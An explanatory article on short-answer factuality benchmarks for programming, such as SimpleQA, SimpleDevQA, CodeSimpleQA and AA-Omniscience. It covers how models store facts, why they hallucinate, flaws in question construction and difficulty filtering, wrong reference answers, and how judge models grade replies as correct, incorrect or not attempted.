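# Short-answer factuality benchmarks for code language models and the scoring of abstention

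## What short factual questions about programming measure

A short-answer factuality benchmark for programming is a fixed set of brief questions about languages, libraries and tools, each with one answer that anyone can look up. Researchers put the questions to a language model, compare each reply with a stored reference answer, and count how often the model was right, was wrong or gave no answer. In *From Conversation to Evaluation*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) illustrate the format by asking which interface in Spring, a Java framework, runs raw SQL database queries. The reference answer is JdbcTemplate.

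Short-answer factuality benchmarks for programming test code language models, which here means any language models that people use for programming, whether or not their makers specialised them in code. A good result on such a benchmark shows something narrower than general knowledge of programming.

### Stored facts and fluent errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model mathematically as a probability distribution over text, which gives each plausible passage a number for how likely it is. To make one, developers build a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a stage called pretraining, they tune these parameters on a huge body of text until the network is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Later rounds of training turn this predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

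A language model learns facts by learning to predict text. It continues "The capital of France is" more accurately when its parameters favour "Paris", and with enough training text they come to do so. Roughly, a model has stored a fact if its parameters alone make the right answer likely, without a search engine or documents. Researchers have often compared such a model to a database. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) credits the first systematic study of this idea to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, which tested what several early models could recall without further training.

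Comparing a language model to a database is misleading in a way that matters for benchmarks. A database holds one record of a fact, and every query reads that record. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether models work this way, using 230 simple facts (such as capitals and company headquarters) in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. They followed two models through training. If all the formats used one store, a fact that a model could already retrieve in one format should have been retrievable in every other format the model had mastered. In about half the cases, it was not retrievable by the expected point. In finished models, they also found small sets of components that one fact needed in one format only. In one model, switching off such a set cut performance on the targeted fact and format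 by 29 to 89 percent, but by at most 8 percent on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format.

A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the passage in which it originally appeared, cut off just before the key name. They count it as known only if the model also answers questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. A model may correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which famous band first played there. The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without intermediate reasoning. Developers probably take care to include Wikipedia in training, so the options of an obscure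 library may be less well stored. Even so, a wrong reply to a short question shows only that the model did not produce the fact when asked in that wording, and the fact may still be in its parameters.

A model that lacks a fact may still produce a confident, plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different expansions, all wrong. Their explanation begins with pretraining. Text contains regularities, such as spelling, that a model can learn from examples, as well as arbitrary details, such as birthdays, that no pattern predicts. A model that has read thousands of birth dates has learned what one looks like, so it tends to complete "She was born on" with a date whether or not its parameters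 hold the correct one.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by way of an easier task. Suppose that a classifier has to sort statements into valid ones and errors, where half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do this job: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and reject it otherwise. A false date that looks as likely to the model as the true one will slip past the classifier, and it is also liable to come out when the model writes. The theorem states that

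error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies among the statements it accepts. For arbitrary facts the ratio is small, since each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small too. In a simplified setting, the result gives a rule of thumb that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss the capitals of countries, which appear many times.

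The bound covers pretraining only, and later training can bring the rate down. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because scoring rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) offers other explanations. It cites a proof that any language model will produce false output on some inputs, and it also points to training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

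Many facts about programming are nearly as arbitrary as birthdays, such as the name of a rarely used option or the release that removed a function. But programmers name things by convention, so an invented method name can look exactly like a real one, and a guessed name is more likely to be right than a guessed birthday.

### Writing code and stating facts

Suppose a developer asks a model for a Python function that removes web addresses from a text. A grader can run the function on a few texts with known correct results and check whether the outputs match. These small automatic checks, called unit tests, are the usual way to grade generated code. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) uses BigCodeBench, a collection of library-based coding tasks whose solutions are graded this way. Unit tests measure execution correctness, which is whether the code does what the task requires.

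Suppose a developer asks which method Android calls when a stopped screen of an app is about to start again. The answer is onRestart(), which also appears in the sample questions of *CodeSimpleQA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Such a question tests factuality, meaning whether a model's statements agree with authoritative sources. Yang and colleagues built their benchmark because they thought earlier programming benchmarks had focused on execution and neglected factuality.

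A grader cannot check the Android reply by running it, because it contains no code. The grader could instead build a small app, stop and restart it, and log which method fires. That approach would work for some facts, but someone would have to write a separate experiment for every question, and many experiments are impractical. *DAInfer+* (2026), a paper on the behaviour of software libraries, notes that testing a library function can be infeasible when its inputs are complicated data structures or when it runs only on particular devices. Its proposed method uses the documentation instead. Other facts, such as what an abbreviation stands for, cannot be checked by running a program unless someone has already written the answer into it.

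Another reason passing tests is weak evidence of factual knowledge is that tests check results, and a program can reach the right result in more than one way. A model that cannot recall the name of a library's built-in function may write out the steps by hand and pass. A model may also name the function correctly but get the surrounding loop wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared models on their own questions and on HumanEval, an older set of function-writing tasks. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, but a small model from the Qwen family wrote code well and answered factual questions poorly.

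Programmers often ask chatbots for knowledge, which suggests that factual ability matters to them. Zhang and colleagues hand-sorted software conversations from WildChat into eight kinds of task. WildChat is a collection of one million exchanges between users and ChatGPT. Questions seeking knowledge made up 39.6 percent of the software conversations, ahead of requests to write code at 32.3 percent. Only about a quarter of the knowledge questions concerned a particular piece of code. Programmers whose AI agents edit files directly may ask fewer knowledge questions than these chat users did.

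### Why one short answer, and what it costs

Programming questions often get long replies. Asked how best to handle database transactions in Spring, a model might recommend an annotation, mention two alternatives, describe the default settings and warn about a common mistake. A grader would have to split the reply into separate claims, find a source for each, and decide whether a reply with nine true claims and one false one is better than a reply with only three true claims. In the SimpleQA paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out that a long reply can contain dozens of claims and that even one arbitrary claim can be hard to check. Some researchers do grade long replies, for instance by checking biographies claim by claim. The SimpleQA benchmark instead includes only questions with a single, indisputable answer, so the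 grader just compares two short pieces of text, which another language model can do quickly and cheaply.

The restriction leaves out much of what developers want to know. Zhang and colleagues checked 1,000 of the knowledge dialogues and found that only about 17 percent had a single answer that was stable over time and supported by evidence. Many of the others contained wrong answers, and many of the rest allowed several good ones. The transactions question above doesn't fit the format, and neither does most advice about design.

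Wei and colleagues say they do not know whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They gave 16 models five short questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, both one at a time and combined into a longer request for all five facts. Almost every model got more facts right when asked one question at a time. Within the long replies, accuracy fell steadily from 51 percent for the first fact requested to 30 percent for the fifth.

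The study also found that a model was more likely to get a fact wrong after getting several wrong. This is harder to interpret, because half the topics were deliberately obscure, and a model that has missed three facts about an obscure topic would probably miss the fourth anyway. The drop in accuracy between single questions and long requests does not have this weakness, because it was measured on the same facts. The study gives good reason not to assume that short-answer accuracy carries over to long replies. But its models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and its topics were encyclopaedic, so it provides little evidence of how much accuracy a leading model of 2026 would lose when explaining a software library.

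There is even less evidence that factual knowledge carries over to writing code. Zhang and colleagues found a link across models between factual answers and HumanEval results, but more capable models may simply be better at both. The link does not show that teaching a model more facts about a library would make its programs work more often.

### From SimpleQA to programming

OpenAI released SimpleQA on 30 October 2024, after older question sets such as TriviaQA (2017) had become too easy for the best models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presents it as a harder replacement that is still simple to run. Hired writers composed its 4,326 general-knowledge questions, on subjects from science to television, and tested them against OpenAI's own models. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

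Besides counting facts, Wei and colleagues wanted to see whether models "know what they know". They describe the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and does not attempt those on which it is not confident. Grading replies only as right or wrong would not separate wrong answers from abstentions, so the judge model, the language model that compares each reply with the reference answer, chooses among three grades. A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even in a hedged way. It is not attempted if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it, as when the model replies that it does not know.

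*Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed SimpleQA within weeks. The team, at the online retailer Alibaba, assembled 3,000 questions on the same principles. They said in their conclusion that they hoped to extend the work to specialised domains, including code.

Programming versions appeared about a year later. In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience, which includes software engineering among its subjects. CodeSimpleQA followed in December, with roughly 1,500 questions in English and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues' SimpleDevQA appeared as a preprint the same month and in a conference volume in July 2026. Its 5,529 questions, in English, Chinese and Russian, derive from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT. According to the preprint, *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025), about three quarters of the questions are about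 programming language syntax and library use, and the rest are about more abstract topics such as algorithms and data structures.

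## What makes a programming question gradable

A judge model can grade replies fairly only if the reference answer is the only correct one. Wei and colleagues therefore required every SimpleQA question to have a single, indisputable answer that does not change over time and is supported by evidence. SimpleDevQA uses the same three conditions. Questions about award winners and birthdays meet them fairly easily. Programming questions are harder to fit to them, because a library often offers several ways to do one job and each new release can change the correct answer.

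### One undisputed answer

A question often has two good answers only because its writer left the scope open. Barack and Michelle Obama met in Chicago, at the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the SimpleQA writers had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where". Programming questions need the same care. In their instructions for generating question-answer pairs, Yang and colleagues reject "Where does error handling occur in JavaScript?" as too broad and a question about the most popular JavaScript framework as open to dispute. They accept a question about which built-in Python function determines a variable's type (answer: type()).

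The Spring question from SimpleDevQA is a harder case. The full question is which API in Spring JDBC, Spring's database module, "can be used to execute raw SQL queries with JSON strings". An API is the set of classes and functions that a library offers programmers. *From Conversation to Evaluation* presents the question in its opening diagram as a model question-answer pair, with JdbcTemplate as the single verifiable answer.

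Spring's own documentation does not support this. *Choosing an Approach for JDBC Database Access* describes JdbcTemplate as the "classic and most popular" approach, but it is one of several. NamedParameterJdbcTemplate wraps a JdbcTemplate and accepts named parameters in the SQL instead of question marks. The programmer still writes and runs raw SQL, so this class fits the question too. So does JdbcClient, which has handled both queries and updates since Spring 6.1, according to HowToDoInJava's tutorial *Spring 6 JdbcClient*. SimpleJdbcInsert and SimpleJdbcCall fit less well, because the programmer names a table or a stored procedure and Spring generates the SQL. The phrase about JSON strings excludes none of these classes, since a JSON string is sent to the database like any other string.

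At least three classes therefore answer the question. JdbcTemplate is the strongest answer, because the other approaches on Spring's page all use one internally. But a model that replied "JdbcClient" would also be correct, and would probably be marked wrong. The question is ambiguous because it uses the word "can", which makes any class capable of the job a valid answer. Asking which class NamedParameterJdbcTemplate wraps would test much the same knowledge and have only one answer.

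*From Conversation to Evaluation* contains another doubtful question-answer pair, about the version-control program Git. The question is which command, in a build script for the Nix package manager, would set Git's core.ignorecase option to false. The reference answer is "git config --global core.ignorecase false". The --global flag applies the setting to all of a user's repositories. Without the flag, the command also sets the option to false, but only for the current repository, and the question does not specify which scope the user wants.

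In the first version of *SimpleDevQA*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reject a real user's question about how to stop other people from editing the same files at the same time in SVN, another version-control program. There are several valid ways to do this. They argue that questions beginning with "what" or "which command" have short and unique answers, while questions beginning with "how" do not. They illustrate this with the Git question, but although its answer is short, the question word does not make it unique.

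### Answers that change with the software

Dividing 5 by 2 with a single slash gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. Defaults also change between versions. Python's pickle module, which saves objects to files, used format 3 by default in early releases of Python 3, format 4 from Python 3.8, and format 5 from Python 3.14. If someone wrote a question in 2024 about the default format without naming a version, the reference answer would be 4, and a model that answered 5 based on the newest documentation would be marked wrong.

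Television series pose the same problem, and Wei and colleagues solved it by asking for a character's partner in a particular season. They did not let question writers simply add "as of 2023", which they thought contrived. For software, a version number can fix the answer in the same way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) requires each question to include all the context it needs, including version numbers. One question about CPython, the standard implementation of Python, begins "In CPython 3.8 or later" and asks for the command-line option that does the same job as a certain environment variable. The answer could still change, because "or later" includes releases that do not exist yet.

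A question about a library's history is safer because later releases can't change the answer. Another example asks which release of NumPy, a numerical library for Python, first let programmers pass an empty list to a particular parameter. The answer is 1.5.0. Such a question is less relevant, though, since a developer with a current copy of NumPy will rarely need to know this.

The Spring question illustrates a subtler kind of change, in which a new correct answer appears while the old one stays correct. Spring 6.1 added JdbcClient in late 2023. The question already had other possible answers by then, since Spring's page for version 6.0, which is still online, offers several approaches. But a new release could also add a second answer to a question that had only one, and checking that the reference answer was still correct would not reveal the change.

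A cut-off date keeps out facts that are too recent for many models to have learned, but it cannot stop a fact from changing afterwards. Wei and colleagues required that every question be answerable by the end of 2023, and Zhang and colleagues chose the end of 2024. Jackson and colleagues instead used the most recent sources they could find, accepting a slight disadvantage for models with older training data, though fewer than 2 percent of their questions depend on information first published in 2025.

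### Evidence, and questions tied to one page

For SimpleQA, the writer of each question supplied a link to a page supporting the answer. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two different websites.

Many software projects, such as Spring, keep separate documentation for each version, which gives the reader a fixed edition to cite that an encyclopaedia article lacks. But agreement between two websites is weaker evidence than it looks, because programming tutorials often paraphrase the official documentation and repeat its mistakes. For an obscure library, the official documentation may be the only source.

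The benchmarks also accept different sources. Jackson and colleagues use first-party documentation and well-recognised publications. Yang and colleagues write that official documentation supports all their answers, yet their sources include the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow and the Chinese developer communities CSDN and SegmentFault. Answers on such sites are often right, but they can be out of date, and the software's maintainers don't have to approve them.

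A question written from a document may make sense only to someone looking at that document. AA-Omniscience is especially exposed to this problem because a program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes, filters and revises all of its questions from source texts, with people reviewing the results. One draft asked what error occurs "in the example of super.prop", referring to an example on a particular documentation page. In JavaScript, super.prop refers to a property of a parent class. The revised question is "What JavaScript error type is thrown when using the delete operator on super.prop?" A programmer who has never seen the page can answer that, or find out by running a line of code.

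The program discarded another draft question, which asked for the exact date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation. Rewording could not fix it, because the date is a fact about a website, not about Python. The question would also have failed the stability condition, since people keep editing the documentation.

Artificial Analysis has made public only a tenth of the 6,000 questions in its original AA-Omniscience set, across all subjects. It keeps the rest private so that developers cannot train models on them. When it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, it compared the scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points on a scale from -100 to 100. Scores on the public questions therefore predict scores on the private ones well. The public questions are a less certain guide to how many private questions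 are faulty, because faulty questions can lower every model's score by the same amount in both sets.

### From chat logs to SimpleDevQA

Zhang and colleagues began with the million WildChat conversations. One classifier picked out 376,888 about software engineering, and a small language model narrowed these to 103,112 about software development. The team sampled 8,786 of them to sort by hand. Only about 17 percent of the knowledge dialogues they checked met the three conditions, so the team generated new questions from the conversations instead of reusing the original ones.

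| Step | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Random sample of development dialogues | 3,000 dialogues |
| Sources | GPT-4o-mini writes search queries, and Google supplies ten pages per dialogue | 30,000 web pages |
| Questions | GPT-4o writes three question-answer pairs per dialogue | 9,000 pairs |
| Quality check | GPT-4o-mini rejects poor questions and, with web search, flags wrong answers for people to correct | 6,020 pairs |
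| Difficulty | Four models try every question | 3,231 difficult and 2,789 easy pairs |
| Human check | Two annotators review each pair, and a third settles disagreements | 2,740 difficult and 2,789 easy pairs, 5,529 in all |

The benchmark's questions are further from what users asked than the phrase "built from real user queries" suggests. The Git question above started as a request for help writing a Nix configuration that installs Git and changes a setting. Another user wanted to know how to write modular, readable code that follows the SOLID principles, five guidelines for software design. The resulting benchmark question is what one of those principles states. GPT-4o chose what to ask about the topics users raised. The team seems to have become more careful in describing this. They called the benchmark "derived from" real dialogues in 2025 and "inspired by" them in 2026.

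Of the questions, 53.7 percent concern APIs and frameworks. *From Conversation to Evaluation* treats this imbalance as a sign of realism, since it reflects what developers want to know. Some of it may instead come from the instructions to GPT-4o, which required concise, indisputable answers. The name of a class or a command meets that requirement much more readily than a point about system design.

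It is also unclear whether anyone reviewed the easy pairs. The 2025 version of the benchmark contained only the difficult pairs, and human reviewers had removed 491 of the 3,231 candidates, or 15 percent. The 2026 version adds the easy pairs and describes all 5,529 pairs as manually verified, but the number of easy pairs was 2,789 both before and after the human check. Either the annotators found nothing to reject among the easy pairs, or they did not review them.

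It is hard to believe that the rejection rate would drop from 15 percent to exactly zero among the easy pairs. It should be lower, because a reference answer that four models independently reproduce is probably right, but annotators also had to reject questions with several valid answers, and four models can easily agree on the most popular one. The 2026 version also repeats the 2025 version's average question and answer lengths to two decimal places, although the benchmark had doubled in size, so the team seems not to have updated every part of the description.

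### The conflicting counts in CodeSimpleQA

CodeSimpleQA describes a process that relied more on people. Eight part-time annotators collected factual statements from documentation and developer sites in English and Chinese and rewrote them as question-answer pairs. Senior software engineers then checked each pair for correctness and clarity, and at least three reviewers had to approve it.

Yang and colleagues report 1,498 questions in the benchmark, 782 in English and 716 in Chinese, but in their section on the dataset they give 1,478, with 762 in English. The larger figure is very probably right, because the question counts in their table of 21 domains, from web technologies (277) to the theory of computation (11), add up to 1,498. The introduction mentions eight domains, but the table and the results both have 21.

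There is a more serious conflict in the account of the human review. According to an appendix, the team started with about 1,500 candidate statements, turned 680 of them into question-answer pairs, and kept 312 after review "to form CodeSimpleQA", but 312 is about a fifth of the published total. The same appendix also gives the number of engineers first as three and then as four.

The appendix may describe an early, smaller version of the benchmark that the team later expanded by the same method, or the 312 may be only the questions that people wrote. A table comparing benchmarks lists CodeSimpleQA's sources as web questions about code, "self-constructed" material and human writers, which fits the second explanation. If so, about 1,200 questions came from elsewhere, and the paper does not describe how anyone checked them.

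Yang and colleagues committed to releasing the benchmark. Counting the questions in the released file would show whether there are 1,498 or 1,478, but not how many the engineers reviewed, unless the file also records where each question came from. Until the team clarifies this, it is safer to assume that CodeSimpleQA had partial human review than that three experts approved every answer.

### Filtering for difficulty

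A benchmark cannot distinguish between good models if they all answer nearly every question correctly, so benchmark developers remove questions that are easy for models. SimpleQA's question writers saw responses from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong. SimpleDevQA classifies a question as easy if GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GLM-4-Plus all answer it correctly, and its main results use only the difficult questions.

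After such a filter, a score is a poor measure of how much a model knows in absolute terms. A model that answers 60 percent of the difficult questions correctly may know far more than 60 percent of the facts developers ask about. Scores also depend on where the filter is set. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, and most models now score lower on it without having changed.

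The filter can also be unfair to the models used for filtering. Suppose GPT-4o and a model not used in the filter each know the answers to 80 percent of SimpleDevQA's 6,020 questions, or 4,816. A question counts as easy only if GPT-4o answered it correctly, so GPT-4o has all 2,789 easy questions right. That leaves it 2,027 correct answers among the 3,231 difficult questions, or 63 percent. If the outside model answered only 90 percent of the easy questions correctly, it has about 2,306 correct answers among the difficult ones, or 71 percent. It would score almost nine points higher than GPT-4o on the difficult questions, even though both models know the same number of answers overall.

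These percentages are invented, but there is a hint of the effect in the published results. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was not part of the filter, scored higher than GPT-4o on the difficult questions, though something else may explain this. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, and if their wording suited it, that could have partly offset the filter's effect.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, provides better evidence. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. They then tested 13 models on the old and new sets. The average score hardly changed, but GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, and two newer Claude models lost 4.0 and 4.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor to Gemini 2.0 Flash, lost only 1.4, which could be chance. Haas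 and colleagues also changed the mix of topics, so their preference for questions the three models had missed may not explain the whole loss. Still, a difference of three or four points between two models means little if only one of them was used to select the questions.

Wei and colleagues worried about a simpler version of this problem, that SimpleQA might be hard for OpenAI's models but easy for other companies' models. They tested Anthropic's Claude models, which also scored low. This result rules out a large distortion, but a distortion of a few points is still possible.

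In SimpleDevQA, the filter also changed the balance of languages. In the final benchmark, 69 percent of the English questions are easy, compared with 46 percent of the Russian questions and 35 percent of the Chinese. English makes up 37 percent of the full benchmark but only 23 percent of the difficult part, almost half of which is Chinese. An overall score on the difficult questions therefore depends heavily on how well a model handles Chinese.

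### Wrong reference answers

Filtering for difficulty also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, well-informed models will disagree with it, and the question will look difficult. For example, if 5 percent of SimpleDevQA's 6,020 questions had wrong reference answers before the human check, almost none of those questions would pass as easy, so they would make up about 9 percent of the difficult ones.

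Wei and colleagues estimated how many mistakes remained in SimpleQA by having a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers as wrong. The team found that the grader was mistaken in 15 cases, and that the third person had given an incomplete answer or misread a source in 13 others. The remaining 28 revealed real problems with the questions, so the team estimated that about 3 percent of the benchmark's questions were flawed. Some were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. Some had two correct answers, and for others reputable sources disagreed.

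This check finds a mistake only when the third person disagrees with the reference answer. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. If an article there is wrong, all three people may have copied the same error, and the check would count the answer as right. The true error rate could be somewhat higher than 3 percent.

Haas and colleagues at Google reviewed the questions again and removed more than three quarters of them, mostly for reasons other than errors. Many were near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The team also removed 809 questions because the owners of the source websites had asked AI companies not to use their content, and several hundred more to balance the topics and types of answer. They checked the remaining 1,218 questions against the original sources and the replies of models with web search. They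 then removed 145 of these, or 12 percent, that were clearly ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and corrected others.

The 12 percent figure is consistent with the estimate of 3 percent. By this stage Haas and colleagues had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and wrong reference answers are more common among these. They also removed numerical questions whenever the sources differed too much, so some of the removed reference answers may have been right. Still, the comparison suggests that a benchmark with few errors overall can have a much higher error rate among its hardest questions, which distinguish the best models from one another.

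They also graded numbers less strictly. The reference answer for the number of UN volunteers in 2019 had been 8,282, and a model that replied 8,333 got no credit. The new reference answer accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Together, this change and the removal of conflicting questions raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4 percent. Removing the easiest remaining questions then lowered it to 55.6 percent.

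Numerical ranges would be of little use for programming questions, where a port number or version number is either right or wrong. The closest equivalent would be a list of acceptable answers, which for the Spring question would contain JdbcTemplate, NamedParameterJdbcTemplate and JdbcClient. Some answers would also be easier to check than trivia answers, because a reviewer can run the code and see, for example, which error JavaScript produces.

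Wrong reference answers put a ceiling on scores. If 3 percent of them are wrong, a model that knows every fact will score about 97 percent, and the missing 3 percent will look like hallucinations because the judge will mark the model's confident, correct answers as incorrect. This hardly matters while models fail half the questions, but once a model's error rate falls to 10 percent, almost a third of its apparent errors may be due to wrong reference answers. None of the papers introducing CodeSimpleQA, SimpleDevQA and AA-Omniscience estimates how many of its reference answers are wrong, so the ceiling for programming questions is still unknown.

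## Correct, incorrect and not attempted

Even when a question and its reference answer are sound, each reply still has to be checked against that answer. People could do this, but slowly, since SimpleDevQA's main results cover more than 170,000 replies (21 models, 2,740 difficult questions and three runs of each). The benchmarks therefore use a judge model, and the wording of its instructions determines the grade in many cases that the short definitions leave open.

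### What the judge model does

SimpleQA set the pattern for this grading. For each reply, a program fills in a fixed prompt with the question, the reference answer (called the "gold target") and the reply. The prompt also contains worked examples, mostly about the names of Barack Obama's children, with a grade and reasons for each. The judge, which for Wei and colleagues was a version of ChatGPT, returns one letter: A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted. The judge compares the reply with the reference answer and has no documents to check either against, so a wrong reference answer usually leads to a wrong grade.

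SimpleQA's three definitions amount to two tests in a fixed order. The judge first checks whether the reply contradicts the reference answer, and marks it incorrect if it does. Otherwise, the reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and not attempted if it doesn't. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. A reply that names Weghorst and adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, however unsure it sounds. A reply that tells the user to search the internet is not attempted.

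CodeSimpleQA and SimpleDevQA adopt these definitions with one addition. Yang and colleagues and *From Conversation to Evaluation* both count a contradiction even if the reply later corrects it. A reply that names the wrong function and corrects it in the next sentence is therefore graded incorrect, even though the reader ends up with the right function.

Jackson and colleagues use four grades for AA-Omniscience. The extra grade, partially correct, is for a reply that is accurate and nearly complete but gives the wrong level of detail. One of their questions asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is incorrect. They define not attempted more narrowly than Wei and colleagues do, as a reply that gives no answer, for instance because the model says it lacks the knowledge or needs more context.

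Two papers from 2026 use the three grades for other purposes and rewrite the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies how well phrases such as "probably" convey a model's actual chance of being right. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to store new information in a model's parameters and uses SimpleQA to check that the model has not lost its old knowledge.

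### Seven replies to one question

The CPython question from AA-Omniscience illustrates the differences. When Python imports a file of code, it normally saves a compiled copy in a folder called \_\_pycache\_\_. Setting the environment variable PYTHONPYCACHEPREFIX makes Python save these copies somewhere else. The task is to name the value of the command-line option -X that does the same. The reference answer is pycache_prefix=PATH, where PATH stands for the folder the user chooses.

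The table applies four published prompts to seven possible replies. Only the second reply comes from one of the prompts. The other six are invented, and their grades are what a judge following the wording closely would probably return. The option pycache_dir does not exist.

| Reply | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience | Yeh and colleagues | *Cortex* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pycache_prefix=PATH" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
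| "pycache_prefix=DIR" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "I think it's pycache_prefix=PATH, but check the documentation" | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "Either pycache_prefix=PATH or pycache_dir=PATH" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct or incorrect | Incorrect |
| "I don't know, but it could be pycache_prefix=PATH or pycache_dir=PATH" | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct or incorrect | Incorrect or not attempted |
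| "pycache_prefix" | Not attempted | Partially correct | Correct or incorrect | Incorrect |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |

The prompts match in how they grade plain answers, plain refusals and mild hedges, but differ on replies that offer several candidates, disclaim knowledge or leave something out.

### Incomplete replies

The reply "pycache_prefix" names the right option but omits the path, and the option does not move anything without one. Under SimpleQA's definition, the reply counts as not attempted because it is missing part of the reference answer and contradicts none of it. A judge could also mark it correct, because the grading prompt says not to penalise a reply for omitting what the question makes obvious. For example, "San Francisco" is enough when the reference answer is "San Francisco, California".

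SimpleQA's examples complicate the definition. If a model is asked for the names of Obama's children and replies "Malia.", the grading prompt classifies the reply as incorrect. If the model instead says that there are two children, names Malia, and says it is unsure about the other, the prompt classifies the reply as not attempted. Both replies give one of the two names, and neither contains a false statement.

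One reasonable way to reconcile these examples is to read "contradicts" as covering what a reply implies as well as what it states. Naming one child when asked for a list implies that Obama has only one, but he has two. The longer reply avoids this implication by mentioning the second child. This reading is not in the prompt, however, and it does not help with answers that are not lists, since giving only a year, for example, implies nothing false about the month.

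In practice, the SimpleQA judge seems to have been strict about incomplete answers too. It graded people's answers to 1,000 questions, and Wei and colleagues found that seven of those it marked incorrect were only incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for the month and year. They still counted all seven as incorrect, but under their published definition, at least the answers that gave only a year should have been graded as not attempted.

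SimpleDevQA's definition is more explicit. *From Conversation to Evaluation* classes a reply as not attempted if the model refuses, admits that it cannot answer, or gives a partial answer that does not contradict the reference answer. The *Cortex* prompt instead lists "incomplete" among the reasons for marking a reply incorrect. It reserves not attempted for models that say they do not know, refuse, or are too vague to make a factual claim.

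AA-Omniscience's partial grade keeps incomplete answers apart from both errors and refusals, but the prompt by Jackson and colleagues applies it inconsistently. The grade also covers replies that give more detail than required. Under the prompt, if the reference answer for a company's profit is 28 million dollars, a reply of 28.1 million is partially correct because of the extra detail. Yet a reply of 100.2 million is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, on the ground that it agrees to the last significant figure. Both replies add one decimal place to a whole number of millions, so a judge has no principled way to grade similar replies.

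### Hedges, disclaimers and guesses

SimpleQA grades the answer a reply gives, regardless of how confidently it is stated. "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is graded correct, and a wrong name introduced by "it may be the case that" is graded incorrect. If hedged wrong answers were not graded incorrect while hedged right answers still earned credit, a model could put "I think" before every guess and never be marked wrong. The drawback of ignoring confidence is that a cautious error gets the same grade as a confident one, although the confident one is more likely to mislead a user.

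AA-Omniscience treats an outright disclaimer differently from a hedge. In one example from the grading prompt by Jackson and colleagues, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy (the correct answer is Carl Ginet). The model replies that it is not aware of who proposed it, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This reply is graded not attempted because the model has said that it does not know. Under SimpleQA's prompt it would be incorrect, like that prompt's example of a model that offers several possible pairs of names for Obama's children.

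Each approach has some merit. A user who reads the fake-barns reply knows not to rely on it, so grading it like a confident error seems harsh. But the model has still given the user a wrong name, and the user may remember the name and forget the warning. The example also fits badly with AA-Omniscience's own definition, which counts a reply as not attempted only if it gives no answer.

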